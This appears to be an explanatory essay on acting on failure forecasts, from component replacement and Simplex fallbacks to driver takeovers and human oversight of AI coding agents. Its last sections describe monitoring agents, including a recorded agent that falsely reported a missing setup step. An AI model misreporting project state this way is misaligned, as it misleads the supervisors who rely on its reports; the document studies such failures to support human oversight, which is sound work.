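W_new = max(0, W_old + log[f₁(x) / f₀(x)])

Readings that fit the changed state better raise the total, W, and healthy readings lower it towards zero. The alarm sounds when W passes a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Suppose healthy readings vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the fault moves their average to 1. With a threshold that allows one false alarm per 1,000 healthy readings, the alarm detects the fault after about 10 readings. Cutting false alarms a thousandfold, to one per million, raises the delay to only about 24 readings.

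### How likely must a failure be?

Suppose the operator can act now or wait until the next decision, and the forecast gives a probability p of failure before then. Acting costs c_p. Waiting leads to a cost of c_f with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_f. This suggests a simple rule, which is to act when:

p > c_p / c_f

If a failure costs ten times as much as a planned replacement, the threshold is 10%.

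The rule can call for replacement far too early because it does not account for the useful life lost in a replacement. The Weibull component in the age-replacement example has a mean life of 88.6 hours and the same tenfold cost ratio. If the operator can act only every 50 hours, even a new component has a 22% chance of failing before the next decision. Under the rule, the operator would immediately replace it with another new component that has the same 22% chance of failing.

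The rule also triggers action too early if the forecast extends beyond the next decision. Suppose a component has a 12% chance of failing within a day but only a 1% chance of failing within the next hour, and a test at the end of that hour will show for certain whether it is going to fail. Under the daily forecast, the rule calls for replacing the component now, at a cost of 1. Waiting for the test costs 0.21 on average: 0.10 for the risk of a failure in the first hour, and 0.11 for the chance of having to replace the component afterwards.

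When decisions are frequent and wear is gradual, however, the rule leads to replacement too late. It does not account for the replacement that a worn component will still need soon if it survives the next hour. With hourly decisions, the Weibull component would stay in use until its risk of failure reached 10% an hour, at an age of more than 500 hours. Almost every component would fail before then. The best replacement age is 34 hours, when the risk is only 0.7% an hour.

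A better rule puts a price on time. If g is the long-run cost per hour and the next decision is Δ hours away, postponing the replacement saves roughly gΔ. The operator should act when:

p (c_f − c_p) > gΔ

This is the condition from the age-replacement model, but it uses a forecast for the individual component instead of the hazard at its age. If the operator decides every hour, the threshold for replacement is a 0.7% chance of failure before the next decision. If the operator decides every 50 hours, the threshold is about 36%, so the operator keeps the component when it is new and replaces it at 50 hours, when its chance of failing before the next decision is 53%.

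### Systems of several parts

*Branching Out* (Koutas and Straub, 2026) extends this reasoning to systems that stop when any one part fails. Each part has its own forecast of remaining life. At each decision, the method lists the possible replacements, works out what could happen before the next decision, and adds the long-run cost of continuing from there. It has to estimate that long-run cost from the whole population of parts, because the next part will not share the current one's forecast.

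Replacing parts together can save money. In one example, every planned visit costs 10, and the two parts cost a further 10 and 40. Replacing them in separate visits costs 70 in total, while replacing both in one visit costs 60. It can therefore be worth replacing the cheaper part early when the other one needs attention anyway. Similarly, when data centre staff have already cleared a server of jobs to replace one chip, it can be worth replacing a second worn chip at the same time.

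In simulations with two parts, the new rules cost up to 35% less than simpler rules that Koutas and Straub had tuned for the task, such as replacing a part when its predicted remaining life falls below a fixed limit. The new rules need no tuning, which helps when there are few past failures to learn from. But the simulations assume that every failure is noticed immediately and that every replacement is perfect.

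### Learning how fast one component wears

Two components of the same type can wear at very different rates. Moradi and colleagues therefore set a separate replacement threshold for each. In their model, a component fails when its measured wear passes a known level, and the operator replaces it when the wear comes within a safety margin of that level. The method has three steps:

1. Work out the best margin for every possible rate and pattern of wear, as if the operator knew them exactly.
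2. Estimate the component's own wear from its measurements so far.
3. Use the margin that matches the current estimate, and update it as more measurements arrive.

Memory leaks show why the margin has to vary. Of the generated applications described earlier, one leaked about 38 MB an hour and another 1.9 MB. If the operator decides once a day whether to restart them, the first needs at least 0.9 GB of free memory to last until the next decision, while the second needs about 46 MB. If both had half a gigabyte left, the operator should restart only the first.

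Early estimates can be wrong, which raises the operator's costs. Moradi and colleagues prove that the extra cost, compared with knowing each component's wear from the start, shrinks to zero as lifetimes and costs grow in proportion, provided the estimates converge on the true values. On real wear data, their method led to lower costs than an established method that is much harder to compute. It suits memory use or a drifting lens, where the operator can measure wear and knows the level at which the component fails, but a coding agent's session offers no comparable way to measure wear.

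### How many alarms are right

When failures are rare, even an accurate predictor gives mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of hours precede a failure, and the predictor gives an alarm in 90% of these hours and in 5% of all other hours. Out of 10,000 hours, 100 precede a failure, and the predictor gives an alarm in 90 of them. It also gives 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 hours. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct.

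If a planned replacement costs 1 and always prevents the failure, the total costs are:

| Policy | Failure costs 10 | Failure costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore all alarms | 1,000 | 500 |
| Replace at every alarm | 685 | 635 |

Acting on the alarms is worthwhile only if a failure does more than 6.5 times as much harm as acting on one alarm, because there are 6.5 alarms for each failure caught. If only 0.1% of hours preceded a failure, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct and this threshold would rise to about 56. A predictor can therefore stop being worth acting on when the component becomes more reliable.

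With a failure cost of 10, acting on alarms saves money only if replacing the component prevents at least 65% of the failures that the predictor correctly predicts. Salfner and Malek add that unnecessary actions can themselves cause failures, for example by increasing the load on the system. If one in 20 unnecessary replacements caused a failure, the saving would fall from 315 to about 68.

An operator can also respond to a weak alarm by preparing for a failure. Salfner and Malek give the examples of starting a spare machine, or saving a checkpoint so that less work is lost. These steps usually take far fewer resources than a replacement, so they can be worthwhile at a lower probability of failure. But a checkpoint saved after the alarm may already contain corrupted data, so the operator should keep earlier ones too.

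### Warning signals in robots

Several recent experiments have tested failure forecasts on robot policies, neural networks that turn camera images into movements. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines two signals. Novelty measures how far the current images differ from those in successful runs. Uncertainty measures how scattered the policy's plans are when it generates many from the same image. Scatter depends on whether the plans fall into clear groups, not on how far apart they are, because a robot that could pass an obstacle on either side will produce very different plans without being in trouble.

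They tested the signals on three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair, and changed the objects or starting positions to provoke failures. They set the alarm limits using only successful runs. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs left alone | Average time of a correct alarm (share of maximum run length) |
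|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal, sensitive limits | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| Both signals, sensitive limits | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both signals, stricter limits | 72% | 84% | 47% |

These false-alarm rates are high for ordinary use. If one run in ten failed, only about 22% of alarms would be correct with the sensitive limits on both signals, and about 33% with the stricter limits.

The length of a run can make a warning signal look better than it is. A failing robot often keeps trying until the time limit, so any score that accumulates over the run will be higher for failures. Römer and colleagues found that such scores detected failed runs mainly by their length, and very late.

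*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure from the size of a robot's planned movements and how much each plan contradicts the previous one. Its detector averaged an AUROC of 0.76 on the first quarter of each simulated run. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A quarter of a long, failing run contains more steps than a quarter of a short, successful one, so run length may have helped here too. On a real robot of a different design from the training robot, the detector was right in 6 of 12 attempts at one task and 5 of 12 at another, which is about as accurate as random guessing. Two competing detectors did worse.

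Even a perfect forecast may be of little value if acting on it takes a lot of time or other resources. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of simulated robots at many points in 1,562 runs, then replayed the simulation from those points more than 128,000 times. They used the results to calculate when it is worth stopping a run, resetting the robot and starting again. Every failure in their data was a run that reached the time limit, so stopping a failing run early saved only the remaining time. A false alarm threw away a run that would have succeeded and required a reset and another attempt.

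Under these conditions, even a detector that caught every failure at the very start would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. A simple monitor that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate, did worse than never stopping at all. If failures damaged the robot or injured someone, many more false alarms would be acceptable.

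Whether acting on a forecast helps also depends on the available responses. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 had a saved point from which simply continuing gave the robot a good chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, let go if necessary and drew back, raised that number to 34. In other settings, the same script made success less likely.

### Warning signals in language-model agents

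A language-model agent can report its own confidence as it works. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models rate their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step of online research tasks and expert-level questions. Halfway through, neither these ratings nor measures based on the probabilities of the models' words averaged an AUROC above 0.60. The ratings reached 0.85, but only when the agent gave its final answer.

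Treating any confidence below 90 at the halfway point as a warning caught 96% of failures. But only 64% of the runs with a warning failed, compared with 62% of all runs, so the warning was almost worthless. One reason is that agents often abandon a line of search and try another, on average more than eight times per run in one set of tasks. Low confidence in a search the agent is about to abandon is a poor guide to its final answer.

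Li and colleagues also compared two ways of using confidence. Restarting the agent after a low-confidence final answer gave more correct answers than making it stop and reconsider during the run, for a similar number of steps. The restart is reactive, because a low score means the answer is probably already wrong, but it can still prevent harm if nobody has used the answer yet.

Confidence predicted outcomes better in command-line tasks, with AUROC values of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues suggest that an early mistake matters more there because commands change files and settings, whereas a fruitless web search changes nothing. However, these figures come from comparing runs of different tasks, so they may partly reflect the agents' ability to recognise hard tasks.

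*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how large this effect can be. An agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, although it uses no information from the attempts themselves. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives all ten attempts the same score.

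The researchers then compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task in large collections of recorded runs. The early signals they tested included repeated actions, error messages, message lengths and the models' internal activity. Within a task, early AUROC values were mostly between 0.50 and 0.55. When the researchers replayed recorded coding runs with a fixed computing budget, stopping unpromising runs after five turns helped only if the AUROC was at least 0.84 to 0.93.

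Warnings improved as a run went on. In one collection, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. It was also higher for weaker models. Across 17 models, it was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. If this pattern holds, failures will become harder to forecast as agents improve.

Other studies report more success. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predicted failure from a model's internal activity after the first round of interaction. Their series of early checks, with limits designed to let 90% of eventually successful runs continue, saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computing as the best single check. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that such early predictions may reflect the difficulty of the task. If so, a forecast can still save money by ending attempts likely to fail, or by sending hard tasks to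 a stronger model or a person, but it gives no reason to restart the same agent on the same task.

The same paper also cites FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that restarts unpromising coding runs and reduced the amount of text processed by 15% to 20%. It gives no alarms during the first 20 steps and is trained on intermediate test results as well as final outcomes, which may explain why it does better than warnings from the first few turns.

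Agents seem slow to predict their own failure. In *BAGEN* (2026), models estimated whether they could still finish a task within their budget. In runs that eventually failed, they still answered yes more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would save little of the budget.

Repetition and delay are easier to measure, but they often mean that an agent is already stuck. In *Agentic Metacognition*, Xu (2025) proposes handing a task to a person when an agent repeats the same call about three times, takes unusually long or faces an overly complex task. In a test, 83.6% of 517 runs succeeded with monitoring, compared with 75.8% of 512 runs without it. But the monitor made only three handoffs, one of which succeeded, so handoffs cannot explain the 44 additional successes with monitoring. The runs also averaged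 about 10 microseconds without monitoring and 123 with it, far too short for a language model to have done the work.

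## The latest safe moment to switch to a backup or a driver

A system may have to start its fallback because a component's condition suggests it will fail, or because the time left to start the fallback safely is running out. The latest safe moment can pass while everything is working normally.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything, and its brakes and computers may be working perfectly. But it will reach the wall in about 14 milliseconds, and no controller can stop it in that distance.

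Among the states in which the harm hasn't happened yet, only some allow a particular fallback controller to keep preventing it. The latest safe moment to switch to that controller is just before the system leaves this smaller set. A more capable fallback has a larger set, so it can start later.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary lorry. The fallback is a simple controller that brakes in a straight line and slows the car by 6 metres a second every second. At speed v and deceleration a, the stopping distance is:

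v² / (2a) = 900 / 12 = 75 metres

The latest safe moment to start braking is 2.5 seconds before the car would hit the lorry. At a steady 30 metres a second, the car is then 75 metres away. The table shows what happens if braking starts later.

| Time left at constant speed (seconds) | Distance to the lorry (metres) | Speed at impact (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 75 | Stops just in time |
| 2.0 | 60 | 48 |
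| 1.5 | 45 | 68 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 97 |

If the perception module fails when the car is 60 metres away, the car will still crash at 48 kilometres an hour, even if a perfect fault detector applies the brakes instantly. To prevent this, the fallback has to take over at 75 metres, before the module fails, unless the car is already braking hard enough.

The latest safe moment also depends on speed and road conditions. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs 150 metres to stop and must start braking 5 seconds before it would otherwise crash. At half the speed on a dry road, it needs less than 19 metres and can wait until 1.25 seconds before.

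### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture turns this reasoning into a rule for switching between two controllers. The advanced controller, which might be a neural network, performs well, but nobody has verified that it is safe. The simple controller may be slow or cautious, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* calls these states recoverable, and the simple controller can keep the system within them indefinitely.

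Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action, such as holding the current speed.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the system would reach by the next check if it took this action.
3. If the predicted state is recoverable, the system takes the action.
4. If it isn't, the simple controller takes over immediately, from the current state.

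The simple controller can cope with the current state because the previous check established that this state would be recoverable. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the system stays safe as long as it starts in a recoverable state and the predictions are accurate. The argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change that controller. This is a considerable advantage if the controller is a network that they retrain often.

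Some designs ignore the proposed action and assume the worst that could happen before the next check. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains, a common technique is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and the time between checks. Suppose the car in the example could speed up by 3 metres per second every second, and the monitor checks ten times a second. By the next check, the car could be 3 metres closer to the lorry and need 76.5 metres to stop, so the simple controller has to take over at 79.5 metres. With only two checks a second, it would have to take over at 98 metres.

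### Finding the recoverable states

For a car braking in a straight line, a formula gives the recoverable states. For more complicated systems, engineers can either calculate a set of safe states in advance or have the monitor simulate the fallback's manoeuvre during operation. The simulation has to end in a state known to be safe. A car can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its safe state might be circling at a safe height.

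Both methods have drawbacks, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Sets calculated in advance often leave out many safe states, and the calculation may be impossible for complex systems. Simulations adapt better to new surroundings but become less reliable the further ahead they predict.

If the safe set leaves out states that are actually safe, the system switches away from the advanced controller too early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reduces this unnecessary switching by using several simple controllers and building a safe set for the current context. In tests on a physical path-following robot, the approach kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults. It also worked with an advanced controller that had learned by imitation.

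In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace verifying the fallback in advance. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general idea as a fallback that keeps proposing escape plans while the monitor checks each one. If the fallback can't find a new safe plan, the system follows the last one that passed. A neural network can therefore serve as the fallback even if some of its proposals are unsafe.

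The system also needs a rule for returning control to the advanced controller. If it returns control as soon as the danger recedes, the advanced controller may immediately repeat the action that caused the switch, making the car alternate between driving normally and braking hard. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs that avoid this by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person checking the system.

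Simplex protects against bad decisions only if the monitor has accurate information about the state of the system. Suppose a camera with a shifted lens places the lorry 120 metres away when it is 70 metres away. The monitor will calculate that there is plenty of room, and the car will pass its latest safe moment without switching. The monitor in a car with a perception module that may be faulty therefore needs a separate source of distance measurements, such as radar.

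### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft use the same principle, but the advanced controller is a human pilot and the fallback is software. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

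Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Spoken warnings sounded in the cockpit, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

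The system acts when the time for a recovery is about to run out, without having to detect whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or disoriented. It waits that long because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and an unnecessary recovery would disrupt the mission.

To find out how long the system could wait before taking over, researchers in a 1995 study asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and to pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured each recovery by the "time available", which is zero when the aircraft would just scrape the ground. From the results, the developers set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system takes over with less time than that available, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the recovery does not count as a nuisance.

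The developers' priorities, in order, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. It makes sense to put preventing collisions last, because a system can't prevent them if pilots switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, or choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying.

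*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, and the head of the company's Israeli division said in December 2026 that the system had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). AFRL and Lockheed Martin both helped to develop the system. Their counts are good evidence that it can save lives, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes it failed to prevent. AFRL says it can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

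Two recent incidents in Taiwan, whose older F-16s do not yet have Auto GCAS, show where it could help and where it might not. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a pilot lost consciousness and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before waking up after repeated radio calls from another pilot. Auto GCAS is designed for this situation. A month later, another F-16 disappeared at night. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that its pilot had described a fault in the mission computer that hid the aircraft's flight path and altitude. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS could not have acted if that computer had failed, because it relies on the computer's data. A fallback needs to be independent of the component whose failure it is meant to cover.

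### When the fallback is a person

Software can start a recovery almost instantly, but a driver needs time to take over, so the handoff has to start earlier. If the driver in the braking example needs T seconds before braking, the distance required is:

30T + 75 metres

A driver who needs 4 seconds to take over requires 195 metres to stop, and one who needs 10 seconds requires 375 metres. If the car's sensors can recognise a stationary lorry only from 200 metres, the driver has at most 4.2 seconds to take over, even if the warning comes as soon as the sensors recognise the lorry.

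Takeover times also vary between drivers, so a warning based on the average will be too short for many of them. Suppose the times follow a log-normal distribution, in which most values are fairly short but a few are very long, with a median of 4 seconds and one driver in 20 taking more than 10. These figures are invented, and real ones would depend on the driver, the road and what the driver was doing.

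| Time allowed for takeover (seconds) | Drivers not ready in time |
|---|---|
| 4.7 (the average takeover time) | 39% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 7 | 16% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 15 | 1% |

A designer therefore needs to know how long the slowest drivers take to regain control. Drivers who take over quickly may still drive badly. A driver may grip the wheel in two seconds but steer into the next lane without checking it, and a study that measures only the time to the first movement would record this as a fast takeover.

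Some drivers take control before the car prompts them to. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 owners of partly automated cars. One avoided using the system in crowded tourist areas, and another reported that the car would try to stop at the top of a hill, apparently because it couldn't detect the road beyond. Such experience can help drivers take over early, but those interviewed had no good way to check whether their theories about the car were correct.

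### Transition demands and minimum-risk manoeuvres

How long a driver needs to take over depends partly on what the rules allow the driver to do while the automation is on. At Level 2 of driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road all the time. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching but must be ready to take over when the car signals.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which do all the driving while they are active. It came into force in January 2021, and amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometres an hour and added provisions on lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). When the car asks the driver to take over, which is called a transition demand, it must switch off any built-in screen the driver is using for something else (copy of the regulation on MarkLines).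 If the driver does not respond appropriately, the car must be able to perform by itself a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which is a controlled stop meant to minimise danger to the car and other traffic.

A car that can stop by itself has two deadlines, one for asking the driver to take over and a later one for starting to brake. If the car in the example learns of the lorry from 400 metres away and immediately issues a transition demand, it can wait 10.8 seconds for the driver before it has to brake at full force. For a gentler stop, slowing by 3 metres per second every second, it can wait only 8.3 seconds. Either way, the car avoids hitting the lorry even if the driver has fallen asleep.

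Stopping in a motorway lane can be dangerous because the car becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it. Reaching the hard shoulder may be safer, if the system can still detect its surroundings well enough to get there. The best stopping place may also come before the point where the system would otherwise have to brake, which is another reason to act early.

A UN regulation published on EUR-Lex covers driver-assistance systems, which support the driver without completely taking over, and leaves responsibility with the driver throughout. Such a system may therefore rely on a person who is legally in charge but has stopped paying attention.

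In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They do not cover assistance systems, and the UN expects them to come into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Manufacturers will have to provide evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk and monitor its performance after launch. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, explains that the rules emphasise a "safety case", a structured argument based on evidence, over a single performance threshold. A driverless robotaxi has nobody to answer a transition demand, so the manufacturer would have to show that the car's own fallback starts in time.

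### Autopilot's last second

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver is supposed to supervise it at all times. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact (NHTSA, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, 2022).

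At the speed in the braking example, a car one second from impact is 30 metres from the obstacle. A driver who immediately braked at full force would still hit it at 84 kilometres an hour, and one who needed a second to react would hit it before braking. The driver formally had control, but the latest safe moment to hand over had already passed. Counting only crashes in which Autopilot was on at impact would miss some of these cases, even though the system had been driving until just before.

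In the crashes with video, drivers could have seen the emergency scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the example, that would leave them 5.5 seconds to react before the car had to start braking. But in the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 2 and 5 seconds before impact.

All 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel, and nine had received no alert to pay attention until the last minute before the crash, if at all. Hands on the wheel are easy to detect but a poor sign that a driver is ready. In its investigation of one California crash, the National Transportation Safety Board reported that a witness saw the driver apparently looking down at a phone, and that the driver was unsure afterwards whether the object had been a coffee mug or a bagel.

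NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) extends the analysis to more crashes. For 109 frontal collisions, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

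In 82% of 135 incidents involving Autopilot, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. This shows that a visible hazard is not always enough to make an inattentive driver react in time. The data do not measure takeover times, because Autopilot had usually not asked the driver to take over, and they leave out every driver who reacted in time.

In 55 crashes, the driver seems to have turned the wheel slightly and switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Forty-three of these cars crashed within 5 seconds. NHTSA found that other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed their assistance automatically, which makes this kind of accidental handoff less likely.

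Tesla recalled the affected cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls that keep drivers attentive. The crashes in NHTSA's analysis happened before the recall, so they do not show how drivers behave with the newer software.

### How early to warn the driver

A longer warning gives more drivers enough time to take over. With the invented takeover times above, allowing 10 seconds instead of 5 raises the share of drivers who are ready from 66% to 95%. Extra time may also help drivers understand the traffic before they act.

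The objection to warning drivers earlier is that more of the warnings will be false. A lorry 375 metres ahead may drive off, or turn out to be in another lane. Drivers who repeatedly look up and find nothing wrong may stop responding, and the extra seconds won't help if they do.

How much false alarms matter depends on how long the warning already is. Lengthening it from 5 to 10 seconds would still help unless the additional false alarms led drivers to ignore 31% of the requests they would otherwise have answered. Lengthening it from 10 to 15 seconds makes only another 4% of drivers ready, so the benefit disappears if drivers ignore little more than 4% of those requests. Long warnings are therefore easiest to justify where they are rarely false, such as when the car's map shows that the motorway ends in two kilometres.

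The evidence here that false alarms destroy trust comes mainly from pilots, and the comment about turning off Auto GCAS was one pilot's prediction. A sudden pull-up in an aircraft is also much more disruptive than a chime in a car. Auto GCAS avoids most false alarms by waiting until the last seconds to act, but a car that depends on its driver cannot wait that long, because the driver needs those seconds to take over.

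The car can give the driver more time by slowing down as soon as it issues the warning. In the example with the lorry 200 metres away, a car that holds its speed gives the driver only 4.2 seconds before someone has to brake at full force. If the car immediately starts to slow by 2 metres per second every second, the driver has 8.9 seconds. With the same invented takeover times, the share of drivers who are ready in time rises from 53% to 92%.

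A false alarm then means a few seconds of slower driving, a much smaller loss than an emergency stop. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar comparison with lift doors, where reopening unnecessarily is better than closing on someone. But slowing down for no reason can surprise the traffic behind, and a car that does it too often will annoy its driver. Slowing down also requires brakes and sensors that work without the suspect component.

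## When a person should take a task back from an AI agent

A driver taking over from a car has only seconds, but someone supervising a coding agent often has minutes or hours, and can give the task back once the trouble has passed. The supervisor therefore has to decide how long to keep control as well as when to take it.

### Deferring one decision or taking over a whole task

In "learning to defer", a model learns which decisions to leave to a person. The method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains a classifier, which makes predictions, and a "rejector", which chooses whether the classifier or an expert should decide each case. For example, a system that reads X-rays might pass one scan to a radiologist and read the next one itself. The best rejector considers the radiologist's likely accuracy as well as the classifier's, because the radiologist may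 do no better on the scans that the classifier is most likely to misread.

An agent's decisions depend on one another. If it deletes a file, whoever takes over has to manage without it. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a handoff is therefore worth most before an irreversible action and may lose value as side effects build up. The policy in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) compares handing over now with handing over later. One measure in *Learning When to Stop* (2026) counts the cost of the whole task, including the part the expert completes, so an agent scores badly if it hands over too late for the expert to recover.

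Control also lasts beyond a single decision, and changing it has a cost. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, add up three costs at each step:

- the outcome of the action
- the cost of having this person or machine in charge
- the cost of changing control, if it has changed since the previous step

Each switch between AI and human control has a disadvantage, so one long spell of human control is better than ten short ones with the same total length and outcome.

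If the agent only lacks information, it can ask a question and keep control, so nobody has to take over the work.

### Incidents that make further incidents more likely

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's recent errors to decide when a person should step in. It distinguishes false claims about the project (state incidents) from invalid actions (action incidents). In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although the code it had inspected contained that step.

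Earlier errors in a model's context can lead to more errors. Yan and colleagues represent this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. With a single type of incident, the rate at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the baseline rate, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of all past incidents. Each incident adds α to the rate, and β sets how fast this addition fades.

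Suppose an agent has a baseline of 0.1 incidents per hour. Each incident adds 0.4 per hour, and the addition halves every hour.

| Time | Event | Rate just afterwards (per hour) | Chance of an incident in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0:00 | No incidents so far | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0:00 | First incident | 0.50 | 32% |
| 1:00 | Second incident | 0.70 | 41% |
| 2:00 | Nothing | 0.40 | 27% |
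| 4:00 | Nothing | 0.18 | 14% |

This agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it goes without an incident, unlike a worn component, whose risk of failure rises as it runs. Taking the task away after a fixed number of hours would therefore make little sense. The supervisor should take over the task soon after a cluster of incidents and return it to the agent when the risk has faded.

### Do real incidents cluster?

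Yan and colleagues looked for this pattern in two sets of records. The first came from *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of 635,886 sessions in which agents, nearly all of them GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, worked on popular software projects. The researchers labelled incidents in 163 sessions from five projects. They fitted their models to 85 sessions and tested them on the other 78, which contained 52 incidents.

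The second set came from ODCV-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out multi-step tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. Its 950 runs included 9,017 decisions that the researchers could score. Of these, 270 were technical failures, such as calling a tool that did not exist.

For each set, the researchers compared a model that used incident history with one that did not. Both had the same background information, such as which AI model was at work and how far the session had progressed. They scored the models by log likelihood, which is higher when a model assigns more probability to what happened.

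In the 78 coding sessions, incident history raised the score by 15.3 units (90% interval 6.1 to 25.2). About two-thirds of this gain came from predicting when incidents would happen, and the rest from predicting their type. The gain is equivalent to giving each of the 52 incidents about 34% more probability on average. On ODCV-Bench, the gain was 4.2 units per 1,000 decisions (interval 1.9 to 7.0), equivalent to about 15% more probability per failure.

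The result for coding sessions is less certain than its interval suggests. An earlier test on 26 of the sessions found a smaller gain, with a 95% interval that included zero. The researchers had explored the data before they enlarged the test, and the labels are provisional.

Idle time may explain some of the clustering. An agent can make mistakes only while it is working, so its mistakes will fall close together even if none causes another. The 163 sessions lasted six days on average, including idle time, while an incident's effect in the model fades within minutes. The comparison model allows for the age of the session, but not for later bursts of work. Idle time cannot explain the ODCV-Bench result, because that analysis counts decisions instead of minutes.

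Task difficulty could still explain both results, because an agent that finds a task hard will keep making mistakes, as the earlier research on failure prediction also suggests. In that case, a person may be right to take over, but correcting one mistake will do little to prevent the next. If mistakes cause one another, an early correction can stop the whole chain. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that activity and difficulty can produce clusters, and don't claim to have shown which explanation is right.

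### How much a takeover has to save

Suppose each incident in the worked example takes a person four hours to repair, including any further incidents it causes. While in charge, the person prevents all the extra incidents but not the baseline ones. An hour in charge is worthwhile if it saves more than an hour of repairs, so the person should give the task back when the extra rate falls to 0.25 per hour.

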